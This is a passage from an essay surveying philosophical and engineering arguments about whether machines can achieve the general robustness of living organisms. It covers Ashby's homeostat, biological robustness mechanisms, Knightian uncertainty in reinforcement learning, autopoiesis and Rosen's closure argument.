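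The programmer could add a check that compares each price with last month's. This would catch the swapped columns and many other faults, even if nobody had thought of them. Designers can therefore fix the categories in advance without foreseeing every problem that falls under them. Winograd and Flores might answer that the new check would not detect a supplier who halved the number of washers in a packet but kept the price per packet the same. That is true, and some clerks would miss it too, but a clerk who noticed could draw a distinction she had not needed before, between the price of a packet and the price of a washer. The argument from breakdown therefore depends on the claim that a program cannot gain new categories.

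In *Thinking machines*, Winograd traces the difficulties of AI to a philosophical view of thought as a patchwork of separate rational procedures, rather than to the details of circuits or logic.

### Uses that nobody can list

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that no algorithm can go beyond the categories it starts with. They base their argument on affordances, a term from psychology for the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings present to an agent with goals.

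Roli and colleagues start from the premise that nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance. An engine block drives a car, but it can also serve as the chassis of a tractor, hold wine bottles in its cylinders, keep papers from blowing away or crack coconuts on one of its corners. Each use relies on different properties of the block, and the uses people think of depend on goals that keep changing. Roli and colleagues claim that the number of uses is indefinite, not that it is infinite.

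They add that one use of an object does not imply another. Only the block's weight matters when it is used as a paperweight, and no one can deduce from that use that the block will open a coconut.

The next premise is that an algorithm works by deduction within the formal vocabulary its programmer gave it, which Roli and colleagues call its ontology. It can recombine the items in this vocabulary as a child recombines LEGO bricks, in what may be an enormous number of ways. But a child with sticky tape and a cutter can make and join pieces in ways the bricks do not allow, and Roli and colleagues think an algorithm has no equivalent of these tools.

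It would follow that an algorithm cannot find a truly new use. Animals can, and Roli and colleagues give the example of New Caledonian crows, which solve problems that need several tools in sequence. They conclude that some of what organisms do is not computable and that only organisms can exploit new affordances. Limiting this ability to organisms depends on their claim that algorithms cannot want anything, which belongs with the argument about intrinsic goals. The rest of the argument concerns vocabularies and does not involve life.

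The argument is weakest where it moves from "nobody can list the uses" to "no algorithm can find them". Nobody can list all the sentences of English either, but a short grammar can generate sentences that nobody has ever written. Roli and colleagues accept that programs generate new combinations, so they need the stronger premise that some new uses lie outside every combination of the terms supplied. The fact that one use does not imply another is poor evidence for this premise, because a program can start from the object's physical properties instead of its known uses. Given the shape, weight and hardness of the block and a simulation of colliding bodies, it can drop a simulated coconut on each edge and find the edges that crack it, even if neither the program nor its author has a category for nutcrackers.

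Roli and colleagues anticipate something like this. They grant that a program could deduce the use from a rule about breaking things and a list of properties that included hard, sharp corners. But they say the use would then already be implicit in the ontology, and so would not count as new. This sets a very high standard for novelty. One could equally say that every trick a crow discovers is implicit in the eyes, muscles and nerves it inherited and developed. If the program's discovery is not new because the program already had general information about hardness, then the crow's should not count as new either, because the crow already had a general sensitivity to hardness.

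Learning programs raise a further difficulty for this view, because they form categories that no programmer named. Roli and colleagues answer that people still choose the variables, the training scenario and the score that the program has to improve. Jaeger replies similarly that any pattern a program finds was already coded in its data, however well hidden from human observers. But a designer who gives a robot a camera chooses the form of its data without choosing what the camera will record.

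Roli and colleagues' best answer concerns a robot that must open a coconut and has an engine block it uses as a paperweight. By moving about at random, the robot may discover that the block is hard and sharp, and that it slides to the left. Until the coconut is open, the robot has no sign that hardness is worth pursuing and sliding is not. If the solution needs several steps and none of them looks like progress, the robot cannot improve gradually and has to rely on luck. With 100 possible moves, finding the right four in the right order means searching 100 million sequences. Mathematicians, crows and chimpanzees seem to get past such obstacles by an insight into how things fit together, which Roli and colleagues say is not algorithmic.

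This is a serious difficulty for blind trial and error. But 100 million is finite, so the example shows that a search can take very long, not that the answer is uncomputable. A program can shorten the search by trying moves in simulation, or by starting with moves that have opened other hard shells. Something must shorten the crow's search too. Roli and colleagues call this insight, but they would still have to show that no program could do whatever the crow's brain does.

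No single discovery can be uncomputable, since it consists of a finite series of movements that some program could produce. The claim has to be that no one program, fixed in advance, would make all the discoveries that organisms make. That may well be true, but no individual organism, such as a crow, would make them all either.

Roli and colleagues compare their result with Gödel's proof that a consistent formal theory of arithmetic always leaves some true statements unproved. They point out that number theory remains usable because these statements hardly ever come up in practice, and that people can always extend a formal model to cover a behaviour it missed. If the comparison holds, it greatly weakens the argument about robustness, because a program could miss some possible situations in principle and still cope with nearly all those it met. Roli and colleagues do make it very plausible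 that nobody will ever finish a list of uses or disturbances. An engineer can agree with that and look for methods that do not need a finished list.

### Deciding what is relevant

Jaeger and colleagues extend the argument from the uses of objects to everything that might matter in a situation. They call the practical judgement of what matters "relevance realisation" and argue that no algorithm can fully capture it.

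A rule of thumb helps only someone who has already recognised the kind of problem it applies to. "Look for a lost thing where you last had it" saves a great deal of searching, but only once a person has recognised that the thing is lost and not, say, stolen. If a program finds the right rule by searching among rules, this search needs limits too, and setting those limits is another problem of the same kind. A designer can supply several ways of framing a problem, with instructions for switching among them, but Jaeger and colleagues count all of this as one larger frame.

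The regress, which resembles Dreyfus's, shows that no system can choose every frame by a search, so at some point it must respond without one. A bacterium does this with receptors and movements that it inherited. A program can do the same with responses that somebody wrote or that training produced. Jaeger and colleagues would say that an organism's frame, unlike a program's, keeps changing, because its goals, its actions and the opportunities around it reshape one another. But the regress alone does not establish this difference.

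Jaeger and colleagues' account of how organisms cope is more encouraging to engineers than their conclusion. It includes opponent processing, in which an agent alternates between opposing strategies, such as exploring and exploiting what it has found, or concentrating and spreading its attention, and shifts the balance according to how well things are going. It also includes predictive processing, in which an agent gives more weight to signals it predicts well and less to those that keep surprising it. They acknowledge that existing versions of both ideas are computational, but object that these versions take the agent's goals for granted and do not explain where the goals come from. This is a reasonable objection to a theory of life, but it matters less for a machine, which might judge very well what is relevant to a goal that somebody gave it.

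The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith draws a different line in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), between reckoning, the kind of calculation computers excel at, and judgement, deliberate thought that is ethically committed and responsive to the actual situation. Suppose a navigation program sends a driver over a bridge that collapsed last night. Its reckoning may be perfect, since the route is the shortest on its map. Judgement would involve treating the map as a description that could be wrong, and caring about the world it describes. Cantwell Smith does not restrict judgement to organisms, but he thinks the approaches to AI he surveys produce only reckoning. He draws heavily on the philosopher John Haugeland, whose best-known remark on the subject is that "computers don't give a damn" (quoted in The New Atlantis).

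A system may be able to recognise that the map is wrong without caring about the consequences. A car with a camera can stop at the gap and correct its map whether or not it cares about its passengers, and robustness depends on whether it stops. Caring seems more important when nobody has said what matters. A driver who sees an injured stranger on the river bank will abandon the journey, while a car with instructions only about its route and its passengers may turn round and look for another bridge. A programmer could add a rule about injured strangers, but Cantwell Smith would reply that the driver did not need one.

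### Whether anyone could model a brain

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reach a more sweeping conclusion in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), that a machine with general intelligence is impossible. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, summarises their argument as follows. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts how the brain behaves. But the brain is a complex system, and nobody can make such a model of a complex system.

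Landgrebe and Smith think that complex systems cannot be predicted, mainly because averaging over a system's behaviour loses information and because what it does next depends on more of its history than the last step or two. Past samples are therefore a poor guide to future behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith apply this to language too, and claim that there is no distribution from which anyone could draw adequate material to train a program for conversation.

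Rapaport, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, replies that "nobody can" could mean either that no known mathematics is adequate or that no possible mathematics could be. Alan Turing proved an impossibility of the second kind for the halting problem. He assumed that a program could tell whether any given program would eventually stop on a given input, and derived a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith offer no such proof. They survey existing methods and cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg against the prospect of a revolution in mathematics. Rapaport concludes that they have shown at most a practical impossibility with current methods.

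He also doubts that anyone needs to emulate a brain. A program can produce the same results as another system by different means, and since people vary in intelligence, it only has to fall within the human range. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides, which no human driver has. Rapaport quotes Cantwell Smith, who argued in a 1985 essay that every model leaves things out, and that thinking and computing both have to be partial to work at all. If partial models are good enough for people, anyone who claims they are not good enough for machines needs a separate argument.

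Landgrebe and Smith distrust partial models because an approximation of a complex system drifts from reality exponentially. Suppose a car's error about the position of a cyclist doubles every second. An error of one centimetre grows to more than ten metres in ten seconds, so a ten-second forecast is useless. But if the car measures the position again every second, to within a centimetre, the error never exceeds two centimetres. Human drivers also look again instead of predicting the whole journey. However, looking again corrects only errors that a sensor can register, so it does not help when a camera shows ice as wet road.

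## The view that robustness can be engineered

Some engineers and computer scientists think a machine can be robust without being alive, just as a heart-lung machine can circulate a patient's blood during surgery. In their view, organisms cope with disturbances through particular mechanisms, such as spare capacity, feedback, and trial and error, and people can copy these mechanisms without copying life. They can admit that most machines are brittle, but to support their view they need a machine that copes with a disturbance nobody listed in advance, and a reason to think its method would work on a larger scale.

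### Ashby's homeostat

The best early example is Ashby's electrical machine, the homeostat. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), Ashby considered a kitten whose behaviour near a fire is chaotic at first and sensible later. He wanted to know how a purely mechanical system could make such a change without anyone adjusting it.

The homeostat has four units, each with a magnet that can swing to either side of a central position. Each unit sends the other three a current proportional to the angle of its magnet. These currents push the other magnets, whose movements change the currents they send back. Each unit's settings determine how strongly each incoming current pushes its magnet, and in which direction.

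Ashby used the term essential variable for a quantity, such as body temperature, that must stay within limits for a system to survive. In the homeostat, the angles of the four magnets stand in for essential variables, and the limit is about 45 degrees from the centre. The machine works like this:

1. A fast feedback loop runs between the units. If the settings are good, the magnets come to rest in the centre and return there when somebody pushes one aside.
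2. If the settings are bad, the currents drive a magnet further and further out until it passes its limit.
3. A relay then closes, and a rotary switch starts to move through 25 positions, each of which gives the unit different settings. Ashby took the values from a published table of random numbers.
4. When a position brings the magnet back, the relay opens and the switch stops, so the machine keeps the settings that worked.

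Four switches with 25 positions each give 390,625 combinations. Ashby called this kind of system ultrastable. Di Paolo (2006) describes ultrastability as a double feedback, in which one loop connects an organism's behaviour with its surroundings and another runs from the essential variables to the parameters that govern that behaviour.

Ashby tested a single unit by reversing a connection, so that the current pushed the magnet away instead of pulling it back. The first new position of the switch happened to restore stability. When he reversed the connection again, three positions failed before a fourth worked. If the connections to an aircraft's ailerons were reversed, an ordinary autopilot would keep rolling the aircraft the wrong way, whereas an ultrastable one would start changing its own connections once the roll became too large.

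The switch responds only to the angle of the magnet, whatever the cause of the trouble, so Ashby did not need a list of faults. He also tested the machine with complications he had not thought of until he had finished building it. In one test, he joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre, so that they had to move together. This made the machine unstable, and the switches turned until they reached settings that worked. When he removed the fibre, the machine became unstable again, because the new settings worked only while the fibre joined the magnets. Ashby had supplied the possible settings and the limit, but the fibre determined which settings stayed.

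This is a modest case of general robustness in a machine that makes none of its own parts. Time's *The Thinking Machine* objected that a seesaw or a compass needle also acts on its own when its situation changes. But if someone leaves an iron bar beside a compass, the needle will point the wrong way for as long as the bar is there. The compass has a loop that aligns the needle, but no second loop that changes the first when the result is bad.

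The homeostat has more serious limits. Ashby chose which variables it had to keep within bounds, and it can't add others. An ultrastable autopilot that monitored only roll would keep the wings level but wouldn't avoid a mountain. The machine also has to survive the bad settings it tries before it finds one that works, and an aircraft near the ground may not have time for three of them.

The size of the search is another problem. Ashby pointed out that an ordinary linear system with a thousand variables needs at least a thousand correct adjustments, while an ultrastable one needs the designer to specify only about six things. This saves the designer work, but the machine must then find the right settings by chance. Suppose that half of each unit's positions are good, and that the machine is stable only when every unit is in a good one. Four units will need about 16 trials on average. A hundred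 units will need about 10³⁰, which at a billion trials a second would take thousands of times the age of the universe. If each unit could settle separately and keep its good position, the hundred would need only about 200 trials in total. Trial and error can therefore work in a large system only if the system can keep partial successes.

### Mechanisms borrowed from organisms

Organisms also use trial and error, but they combine it with other mechanisms, some of which make it much more efficient. Sussman describes several that he would like programmers to copy. In *Robustness in Biological Systems*, Krakauer sorts mechanisms, some of which Sussman also describes, into seven groups. He calls this taxonomy provisional because biology has no unified theory of robustness.

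The simplest way to make a system robust is redundancy, or having more of something than the job requires. An airliner that can land on one of its two engines is an engineered example. In biology, geneticists often disable a gene to find out what it does, and in many of these experiments nothing visible happens. Krakauer writes this as f(x, y) = f(y), where f is fitness, x is the disabled gene and y is the set of genes that compensate for its loss. He adds that redundancy does not make an individual fitter as long as nothing breaks. More copies are not always safer. In a model of gene networks by Andreas Wagner, which Krakauer reviews, duplicating a few genes or nearly all of them changed the outcome little, but duplicating about 40 per cent changed it most, because it upset the balance among the rest.

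Identical spares may also fail for the same reason. Degeneracy avoids this by having different parts that can do the same job. For example, people can get energy from carbohydrates, fats or proteins, which they digest in different ways, so losing one source need not stop the supply. In software, Sussman suggests giving the same problem to several procedures written independently by different people, then choosing the best answer or taking a vote. Engineers seldom do this on purpose. Sussman thinks it is a false economy for almost everyone to run the same computer systems, because an attack that works on one machine will work on nearly all of them.

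Sussman calls exploratory behaviour, in which one process generates possibilities and another tests them, one of the most powerful mechanisms of robustness in biology. Neither process depends on how the other works. A cell builds part of its internal skeleton this way. Stiff protein tubes grow in all directions, and only those that meet a stabiliser in the cell membrane last. If the stabilisers move, a new skeleton forms to fit them without any change to the way the tubes grow.

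A program can use the same arrangement. Suppose it has to find the width of a flower bed that is two metres longer than it is wide and covers 15 square metres. The equation has two solutions, 3 and −5. A routine that solves such equations may return −5, but the part of the program that draws the bed will reject a negative width, and the routine will then return 3, so it needs no rule about flower beds. But a program that makes many such choices may have to search through all their combinations, and 30 choices with two options each give over a billion. Sussman's remedy is to record, with every result, the choices that led to it. If a failure depends on only three of the 30 choices, the program can ignore the other 27 and try at most eight combinations.

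Compartments save effort in a similar way, by limiting what each change can affect. In most animal embryos, a family of genes sets up a rough coordinate system that divides the body into regions, and cells develop according to where they are. A mutation can then alter one region without changing the others. Sussman compares this to a radio receiver, in which an engineer can replace a simple filter near the antenna with an elaborate filter and amplifier without redesigning the loudspeaker. Krakauer stresses that compartments also stop errors from spreading. A homeostat with a hundred units would need compartments to settle a few units at a time.

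A system also has to detect when something is wrong. In a healing wound, cells that are short of oxygen release hormones that make blood vessels grow towards them, so the body can supply blood to new tissue of any shape without a plan of it. Sussman's engineered counterpart is a program that works out a result by two methods and checks, while it runs, that the intermediate values agree. Similarly, a shopkeeper could add up sales by department and again by method of payment. If the totals differ, the shopkeeper can tell that there is an error without having listed the possible causes.

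Krakauer also describes purging, a mechanism that looks like the reverse of redundancy. A cell with badly damaged genes often kills itself, which makes the immediate loss worse but keeps the damage from spreading through the tissue. This helps only where the body can replace the cell, and nerve cells, which it mostly cannot replace, strongly resist dying this way. Similarly, a company that runs thousands of interchangeable servers can shut down any that malfunctions, but a spacecraft with a single computer should try to keep it running.

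Sussman admits that these mechanisms use extra resources, since redundant systems have more parts and generating and testing wastes effort on failures. Nor can anyone prove that a system will work correctly in situations it wasn't designed for. Sussman thinks engineers should often accept this uncertainty. If an aircraft suffers damage its designers never imagined, he wants the autopilot to try to fly it anyway, and a rule that allows the autopilot to act only where somebody has proved it correct could cause a crash. His own examples also show the danger of acting without proof. A program that relies on a × b being equal to b × a will go wrong, and may well give no warning, if a programmer extends multiplication to matrices, for which the order matters.

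None of these mechanisms depends on self-production, so there is a strong argument that people can copy each of them. It is less clear whether the copies together would produce general robustness. In a person, the mechanisms all operate together at many levels, from the genetic code to behaviour, and no engineer knows how to combine them. Evolution produced the combination without a design, so one approach is to imitate the evolutionary process instead of copying the mechanisms it produced.

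### What reinforcement learning leaves out

Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, propose to do roughly this. They start from the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty. Uncertainty is now called Knightian when no probabilities can be justified because not all the possibilities are known. For example, before the wheel existed, nobody could have given the probability that someone would invent it, because describing the wheel would have meant inventing it.

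Lehman and colleagues think that machine learning has a blind spot for this kind of uncertainty, and they look for its source in reinforcement learning, a method of training a program by reward. The program observes the state of its environment, chooses an action, receives a reward and finds itself in a new state. By doing this many times, it learns a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that makes the following sum as large as possible on average:

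G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁, R₂ and so on are the successive rewards, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Several assumptions behind this scheme exclude Knightian uncertainty before training begins. The most important is that people will use the program in the same world it was trained in, and that this world won't change. Another, built into the discount factor γ, is that later outcomes matter less. If γ is 0.99, a loss of 10,000 points a thousand steps ahead counts for less than half a point now, so a distant catastrophe has almost no effect on the program's choices.

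Training also usually consists of separate episodes that each start afresh. A robot may learn to finish a task slightly faster by straining its motors, because the wear makes no difference within one episode. In real use, the same motors have to do the next task too. Many algorithms also mix old and new experience, so the program can't trace how its mistakes changed as it improved.

The standard objective, which is to maximise expected reward, also does not distinguish between outcomes with the same average. Suppose two taxis each take 40 minutes on average to reach the airport, but one varies by five minutes and the other by twenty. A traveller with a flight to catch will prefer the first, but a program that maximises expected reward need not. A company may also install the learned policy in hundreds of cars, which can then all fail on the same day in the same unusual weather.

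Researchers have relaxed many of these assumptions. Some train programs under random noise, and others train them on a range of tasks, hoping that they will learn how to learn. Lehman and colleagues reply that somebody still has to choose the noise or the tasks. They cite *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by David Abel, Mark Ho and Anna Harutyunyan, for the point that unstated dogmas may obscure the field's larger ambitions. Building on this, they object that nearly all the relaxed versions require a researcher to put numbers on future risks when nobody yet knows what kinds of risk there will be.

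Lehman and colleagues use the example of a mushroom picker to show that a neural network may generalise badly to unfamiliar cases. The network has learned to separate edible mushrooms from deadly ones by the size and thickness of their caps. Given an unknown species whose measurements fall among those of the edible ones, it classes the species as food, whereas a sensible picker would leave it alone because it is unfamiliar. A designer could fix this fairly simply by making the program avoid any species it had not seen. But avoiding the unfamiliar is not always right, since a driver who meets an unfamiliar obstacle on a railway crossing should not stop on the tracks to think about it.

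Lehman and colleagues also argue that preparing for known risks can make a system more vulnerable to unknown ones. An airline that optimised fuel for normal conditions would carry just enough to reach the destination, which would save money until something unexpected closed the airport. Extra fuel helps with a storm, a blocked runway or a lost passenger who has to be taken back, whether or not anyone anticipated them.

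### Learning from evolution

Evolution makes no such assumptions, and some of its products do remarkably well in new conditions. Zebra mussels reached the Great Lakes from Europe in the ballast tanks of ships in the late 1980s, spread quickly and clogged water intakes. Lehman and colleagues attribute this sort of robustness to four conditions that work together:

- Lineages that fail to persist disappear, with no time limit on the test. Trilobites flourished for more than 200 million years before they died out.
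- Life keeps diversifying, so at any time there are many different bets on what it will take to survive.
- Each species creates new situations for others, as tall trees did for giraffes.
- Evolution can revise any part of an organism, including its way of learning.

The survivors tend to have responses that are not specific to one threat. Toads snap at small moving things and avoid large ones. This rule might save a toad from a lawnmower, even though none of its distant ancestors ever encountered one. Lehman and colleagues call this process "diversify-and-filter". They contrast it with the usual approach in machine learning, "anticipate-and-train", in which people collect all the situations they can think of, train one policy on them and release it.

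Zebra mussels are weaker evidence than they seem. Ships have presumably carried many other animals that died unnoticed, so the successful invaders are a selected group. The mussels' ancestors may also have lived through changes that prepared them for American lakes. Evolution as a whole is a better example, since it has continued through every catastrophe so far, but it has done so by producing many variants, most of which failed. A car maker cannot let most of its cars crash to find the robust ones. It could test them in simulation and release only the survivors, but somebody would have to write a simulation that contains surprises.

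Several of Lehman and colleagues' proposals aim to engineer robustness. A language model could invent strange but realistic situations and edit the code of the training environment to include them. They concede that this is still anticipate-and-train, with a machine doing the anticipating. A researcher could go further by using an existing algorithm called SMERL to train many different policies that all succeed under ordinary conditions, and then discarding those that fail on unusual cases. Groups of programs could also set one another challenges that change as the programs improve.

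The most ambitious proposals rely on open-ended search, which has no final goal and keeps producing new things. An algorithm called POET already invents new problems for itself to solve. In artificial-life worlds such as Avida and Polyworld, simulated creatures compete for resources and evolve. Lehman and colleagues would like such systems to evolve new learning algorithms too, instead of relying on the standard ones. For language models, they suggest presenting the training data in the order people produced it, while competing models diversify and drop out when they fail on new material.

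Ordinary evolutionary algorithms would not be enough, because their populations usually converge quickly on one kind of solution to one fixed problem. Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet engineered a simulated world in which evolution keeps producing novelty for very long, and that they knew of no attempt to use such worlds to produce robustness to unknown situations. As of January 2025, they therefore had a promising research programme but no demonstration that it worked. They accept that Knightian uncertainty may be impossible to formalise, but they do not think this rules out their approach, because evolution worked without a formal statement of the problem.

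Roli and colleagues could have made much of this diagnosis, but Lehman and colleagues reject the conclusion that only living things can do better. They state that they are not sceptics about algorithmic intelligence and that nothing in principle prevents machine learning from using diversify-and-filter. Their explanation depends on failures disappearing and varied successors replacing them, not on autopoiesis. A researcher can delete a failed program and copy a successful one without either program producing itself.

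Roli and colleagues would probably reply that a simulation is still a small world, because everything in it follows from written rules. That is true, but evolution on Earth also took place under fixed physical laws. To rule out the proposal, a critic would have to show that physical laws can give rise to novelty in a way that written rules cannot. A more pressing worry is that a world people can simulate in practice may be too simple, and creatures that are robust in it may be helpless in ours.

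### Regulation without self-production

Some theorists of autopoiesis object that Ashby's approach addresses a different problem from theirs. In *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology*, Bich and Arnellos (2012) replied to Tom Froese and John Stewart, who had interpreted Maturana and Varela's theory as a descendant of Ashby's. Bich and Arnellos argue that Ashby uses "organisation" differently from Maturana and Varela. Ashby means a rule that takes a system from one state to the next. The magnets and switches in his homeostat change position but remain the same components. Maturana and Varela mean a pattern of processes that produce the components themselves.

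The cybernetician Grey Walter nicknamed the homeostat *Machina sopora*, the sleeping machine, because it changed only when something outside disturbed it. A cell has to stay active even when nothing disturbs it, because its components are always breaking down. Like Jaeger's thermostat, the homeostat lacks organisational closure, since its units act on one another but do not produce one another.

Bich and Arnellos add that goals and required values are fixed in advance in Ashby's framework, which is fair. They also write that a new type of disturbance would destabilise a system of his kind. They have in mind his later work on regulators, according to which a regulator needs at least as many possible states as there are disturbances to block. Their claim fits the homeostat less well. The glass fibre was a new type of disturbance and did destabilise the machine, but the machine then found settings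 that restored its stability.

Bich and Arnellos give good reasons not to treat the homeostat as a model of life. But their distinction between keeping a variable within limits and producing one's own components slightly helps the case for engineered robustness. If these are separate problems, a designer may be able to solve the first and leave the second to a factory. The designer then depends on the factory whenever a part wears out. If one of the homeostat's valves burns out, the homeostat may reach switch settings that work without it, but no setting can make a new valve. If the relay burns out, the search for new settings never starts.

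## The view that living organisation can itself be built

Some philosophers and scientists agree that the homeostat's dependence on a factory for new parts matters, but see no reason why only organisms could avoid it. In their view, a machine that made and repaired itself would have a living organisation, whatever its material. They have to show that such a machine is possible. Anyone who wants one for its robustness must also show that self-maintenance would make it more robust than ordinary engineering could.

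### Designs for self-maintaining machines

Embodied AI studies machines that act in the world through sensors and motors, such as a robot vacuum cleaner that avoids furniture and finds its own charger. In *Enactive artificial intelligence*, Froese and Ziemke (2009) argue that a loop between sensors and motors is not enough to make anything matter to the machine itself. They set two further requirements. The first is constitutive autonomy, which means that the system produces and maintains its own identity as a distinct thing. The second is adaptivity, and the vacuum cleaner has something like it, since it turns back when its battery runs low. But it has no constitutive autonomy, because a factory made it and it remains the same vacuum cleaner when its battery is flat.

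Froese and Ziemke want machines that help explain natural minds. They accept that an engineer who only wants a useful machine may not need either requirement, but they hope that progress on the scientific problem will also lead to more robust machines. They recall that Brooks, whose robots started the embodied approach, said that living systems still behaved far more robustly than artificial ones and that researchers had perhaps all missed some general truth about living systems.

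The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*, imagines a robot that would come closer. It runs on solar power and moves towards light when its charge is low. Electromagnets hold its modules together, so it falls apart if the power fails. When part of a leg breaks, the robot orders a replacement, checks that it fits, drops the broken piece and attaches the new one. If one of its three processors fails, the other two eject it and carry on until another arrives. Sensors inside its plastic shell detect light coming in through cracks.

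One could object that the robot does not make its own parts. Schwitzgebel replies that people also depend on vitamins and amino acids that their bodies cannot make, and that the robot could at least assemble a leg from three pieces. For anyone who insists that real self-production never stops, Schwitzgebel would put the robot in an acid that eats its shell, so that it had to keep recoating itself with lacquer.

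The comparison with vitamins has some merit, because even a person does not make all the working parts of their own metabolism. Two human enzymes need a helper molecule that the body gets from vitamin B12, which only microbes can make. But the body makes nearly all of its working parts, whereas the robot makes none of its processors, so the robot is more like the car factory whose crew repairs it with ready-made parts.

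The robot would be robust to broken legs and failed processors because its designer gave it detectors, spare capacity and a procedure for ordering parts. An ordinary robot with the same detectors and a good technician would survive the same faults. Being able to replace its own parts means the robot does not need the technician, but does not help it notice kinds of damage its detectors miss.

Whether the robot counts as autopoietic may matter less than it seems. In *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, the biologist Michael Levin argues that no sharp line separates organisms from machines. People who draw one seldom say whether they mean the machines of the last century, today's machines or everything engineers could ever build. They would also struggle to classify a creature made half of human cells and half of circuits. If mutation and selection could produce minds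 by trial and error, Levin sees no reason why engineers should not use the same process, aided by rational design.

He does not conclude that organisms are machines. He thinks calling something a machine or an agent is a proposal about how to deal with it. One repairs a clock by moving its parts, changes a thermostat's behaviour by resetting its goal, and changes a dog's by training it. Experiments then show which approach works for a given system.

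Levin is right that hybrids make a strict division between organisms and machines hard to defend, but things on either side of a blurred boundary can still differ greatly. A laptop does not make its own chips the way a cell makes its own enzymes. Levin's argument removes one reason for thinking that a machine could never have a living organisation, but it does not show that any machine has one now.

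Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, describe what builders might gain by copying organisms more closely. When researchers expose flatworms to barium, which blocks channels that their cells need, the worms' heads quickly disintegrate. The worms then grow new heads that work in barium, changing the activity of only a handful of genes. In newts, a kidney tubule is normally a ring of eight to ten cells. Newts with extra copies of their genome have larger cells, and fewer of them form the ring. When the cells are enormous, a single cell bends round on itself and leaves the usual kind of channel.

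In these animals, construction itself copes with the disturbance. The newt does not assemble the tubule from a fixed list of parts, so it can reach the usual shape with unusual parts. Pezzulo and Levin draw five principles from such cases:

- parts at every scale have some autonomy
- bodies grow by the assembly of active components
- organisms continually rebuild their abilities
- they exploit the physical properties of their bodies
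- signals pass everywhere, so that goals of the whole can guide the parts.

An engineer might follow some of these without building a system that fully produces itself. A construction robot could compare a half-built wall with the intended shape and choose from whatever bricks were available, even if it could not build another robot like itself.

### Rosen's argument

The main objection to building a living organisation in a computer comes from the American theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who revived Aristotle's terms "material cause" and "efficient cause". In the equation b = f(a), the material cause of b is a, the thing acted on, and the efficient cause is f, which does the acting. For bread, the dough is a material cause and the baker is an efficient cause. *A Matter of Time* (2026) explains that a system is closed to efficient causation if other processes in the system produce and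 maintain each of its efficient causes. Rosen held that a material system is an organism if and only if it is closed in this way. This closure is a stricter mathematical form of the organisational closure described by earlier theorists.

Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, set out his model. Let A be the food and raw materials that enter a cell, f the enzymes and other structures that transform them, and B the resulting network of chemical products. Metabolism is then

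B = f(A)

The enzymes wear out, so something has to make new ones from the products of metabolism. Rosen called this function repair and wrote it Φ:

f = Φ(B)

But something must also make Φ. If a new function did so, another would have to make that function, and so on for ever. Rosen avoided the regress by letting B, which the cell already produces, do the job as well:

Φ = B(f)

Food is still allowed to come from outside, but f, Φ and B now all come from within. Rosen then argued that no computer could simulate such a system. In outline, his argument runs as follows:

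1. A computer can simulate a process only if a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, would halt after finitely many steps with the right result.
2. If a system has a model of this kind, one can take it apart, so that each appearance of a component in the model corresponds to a separate physical state.
3. In a closed loop, however, the same component appears both as something made and as something that makes.
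4. Separating these appearances creates new components, each of which needs a maker. Supplying the makers creates more components, without end.
5. No machine finishes an endless task in finitely many steps, so no machine can simulate the loop.

### Programs that write one another

Mossio and colleagues answered with a program. They used the lambda calculus, a formal language from the 1930s that can express everything a Turing machine can compute. In it, any function can take any other function as its input, or even itself, so B can be both a product and a maker. Substituting the equations into one another leaves a single equation:

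f = ((f(A))(f))(f(A))

An equation with f on both sides, as here, can have an ordinary solution, even though it looks like the regress again. The rule "take x, halve it and add one" returns 2 when x is 2, so 2 is a fixed point of that rule. The lambda calculus has an operator, Y, that produces a fixed point for any rule G, so that YG = G(YG). Let G be the rule that turns any x into ((x(A))(x))(x(A)). Then f = YG solves the equation, and B and Φ follow from it. The result is a program f that writes a program B, which writes a program Φ, which writes f. Mossio and colleagues describe this circularity as quite ordinary in programming. Rosen's own proof used a slightly different third equation, Φ = f(B), and they solve that version too.

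Rosen's defenders reply that the loop is impredicative, meaning that it defines a thing by reference to a set that includes it. Jaeger's example is "the biggest fish in the pond". Mossio and colleagues deny that Rosen's equations are impredicative, because the terms refer to one another but not to the set they belong to. They add that computers can handle impredicative definitions anyway, and that a well-known family of programming languages is based on them. A program can also find the biggest fish by measuring every fish in the pond. Impredicativity alone therefore does not put a cell beyond computation.

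In a newer defence, *Genealogies of organizational closure*, Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026) object that Mossio and colleagues allow computations that never finish. If every computation has to halt, they argue, the model runs into Turing's halting problem. To confirm that a network of makers had closed, a supervisor would have to know that none of its loops would run forever, and no general method can establish this for arbitrary networks.

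But the halting problem rules out a single test that works for all programs. It does not prevent anyone from understanding a particular program. And three small programs that always halt satisfy Rosen's equations as Mossio and colleagues write them:

- Φ takes any program q and writes a new program: "given food, return q; given anything else, return nothing".
- B returns a copy of Φ, whatever its input.
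- f is the program that Φ writes when its input is B.

Given food, f returns B; given B, Φ produces f; and given f, B returns Φ. Each step finishes almost immediately, so halting cannot be what makes these equations hard for a computer.

Rubin and colleagues also say that the equations do not represent Rosen's original scheme accurately. This is the better objection, because three such simple programs plainly leave out most of what matters about a cell. But then Rosen's defenders need a more exact statement of the scheme and a proof that no program could satisfy it. Rubin and colleagues call their own conclusions provisional, and they separate three claims that people make when they say that life is not computable:

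- No algorithm can generate the behaviour of an organism.
- No finite set of axioms can capture everything true of an organism.
- Treating an organism as a processor of symbols cannot explain its mind.

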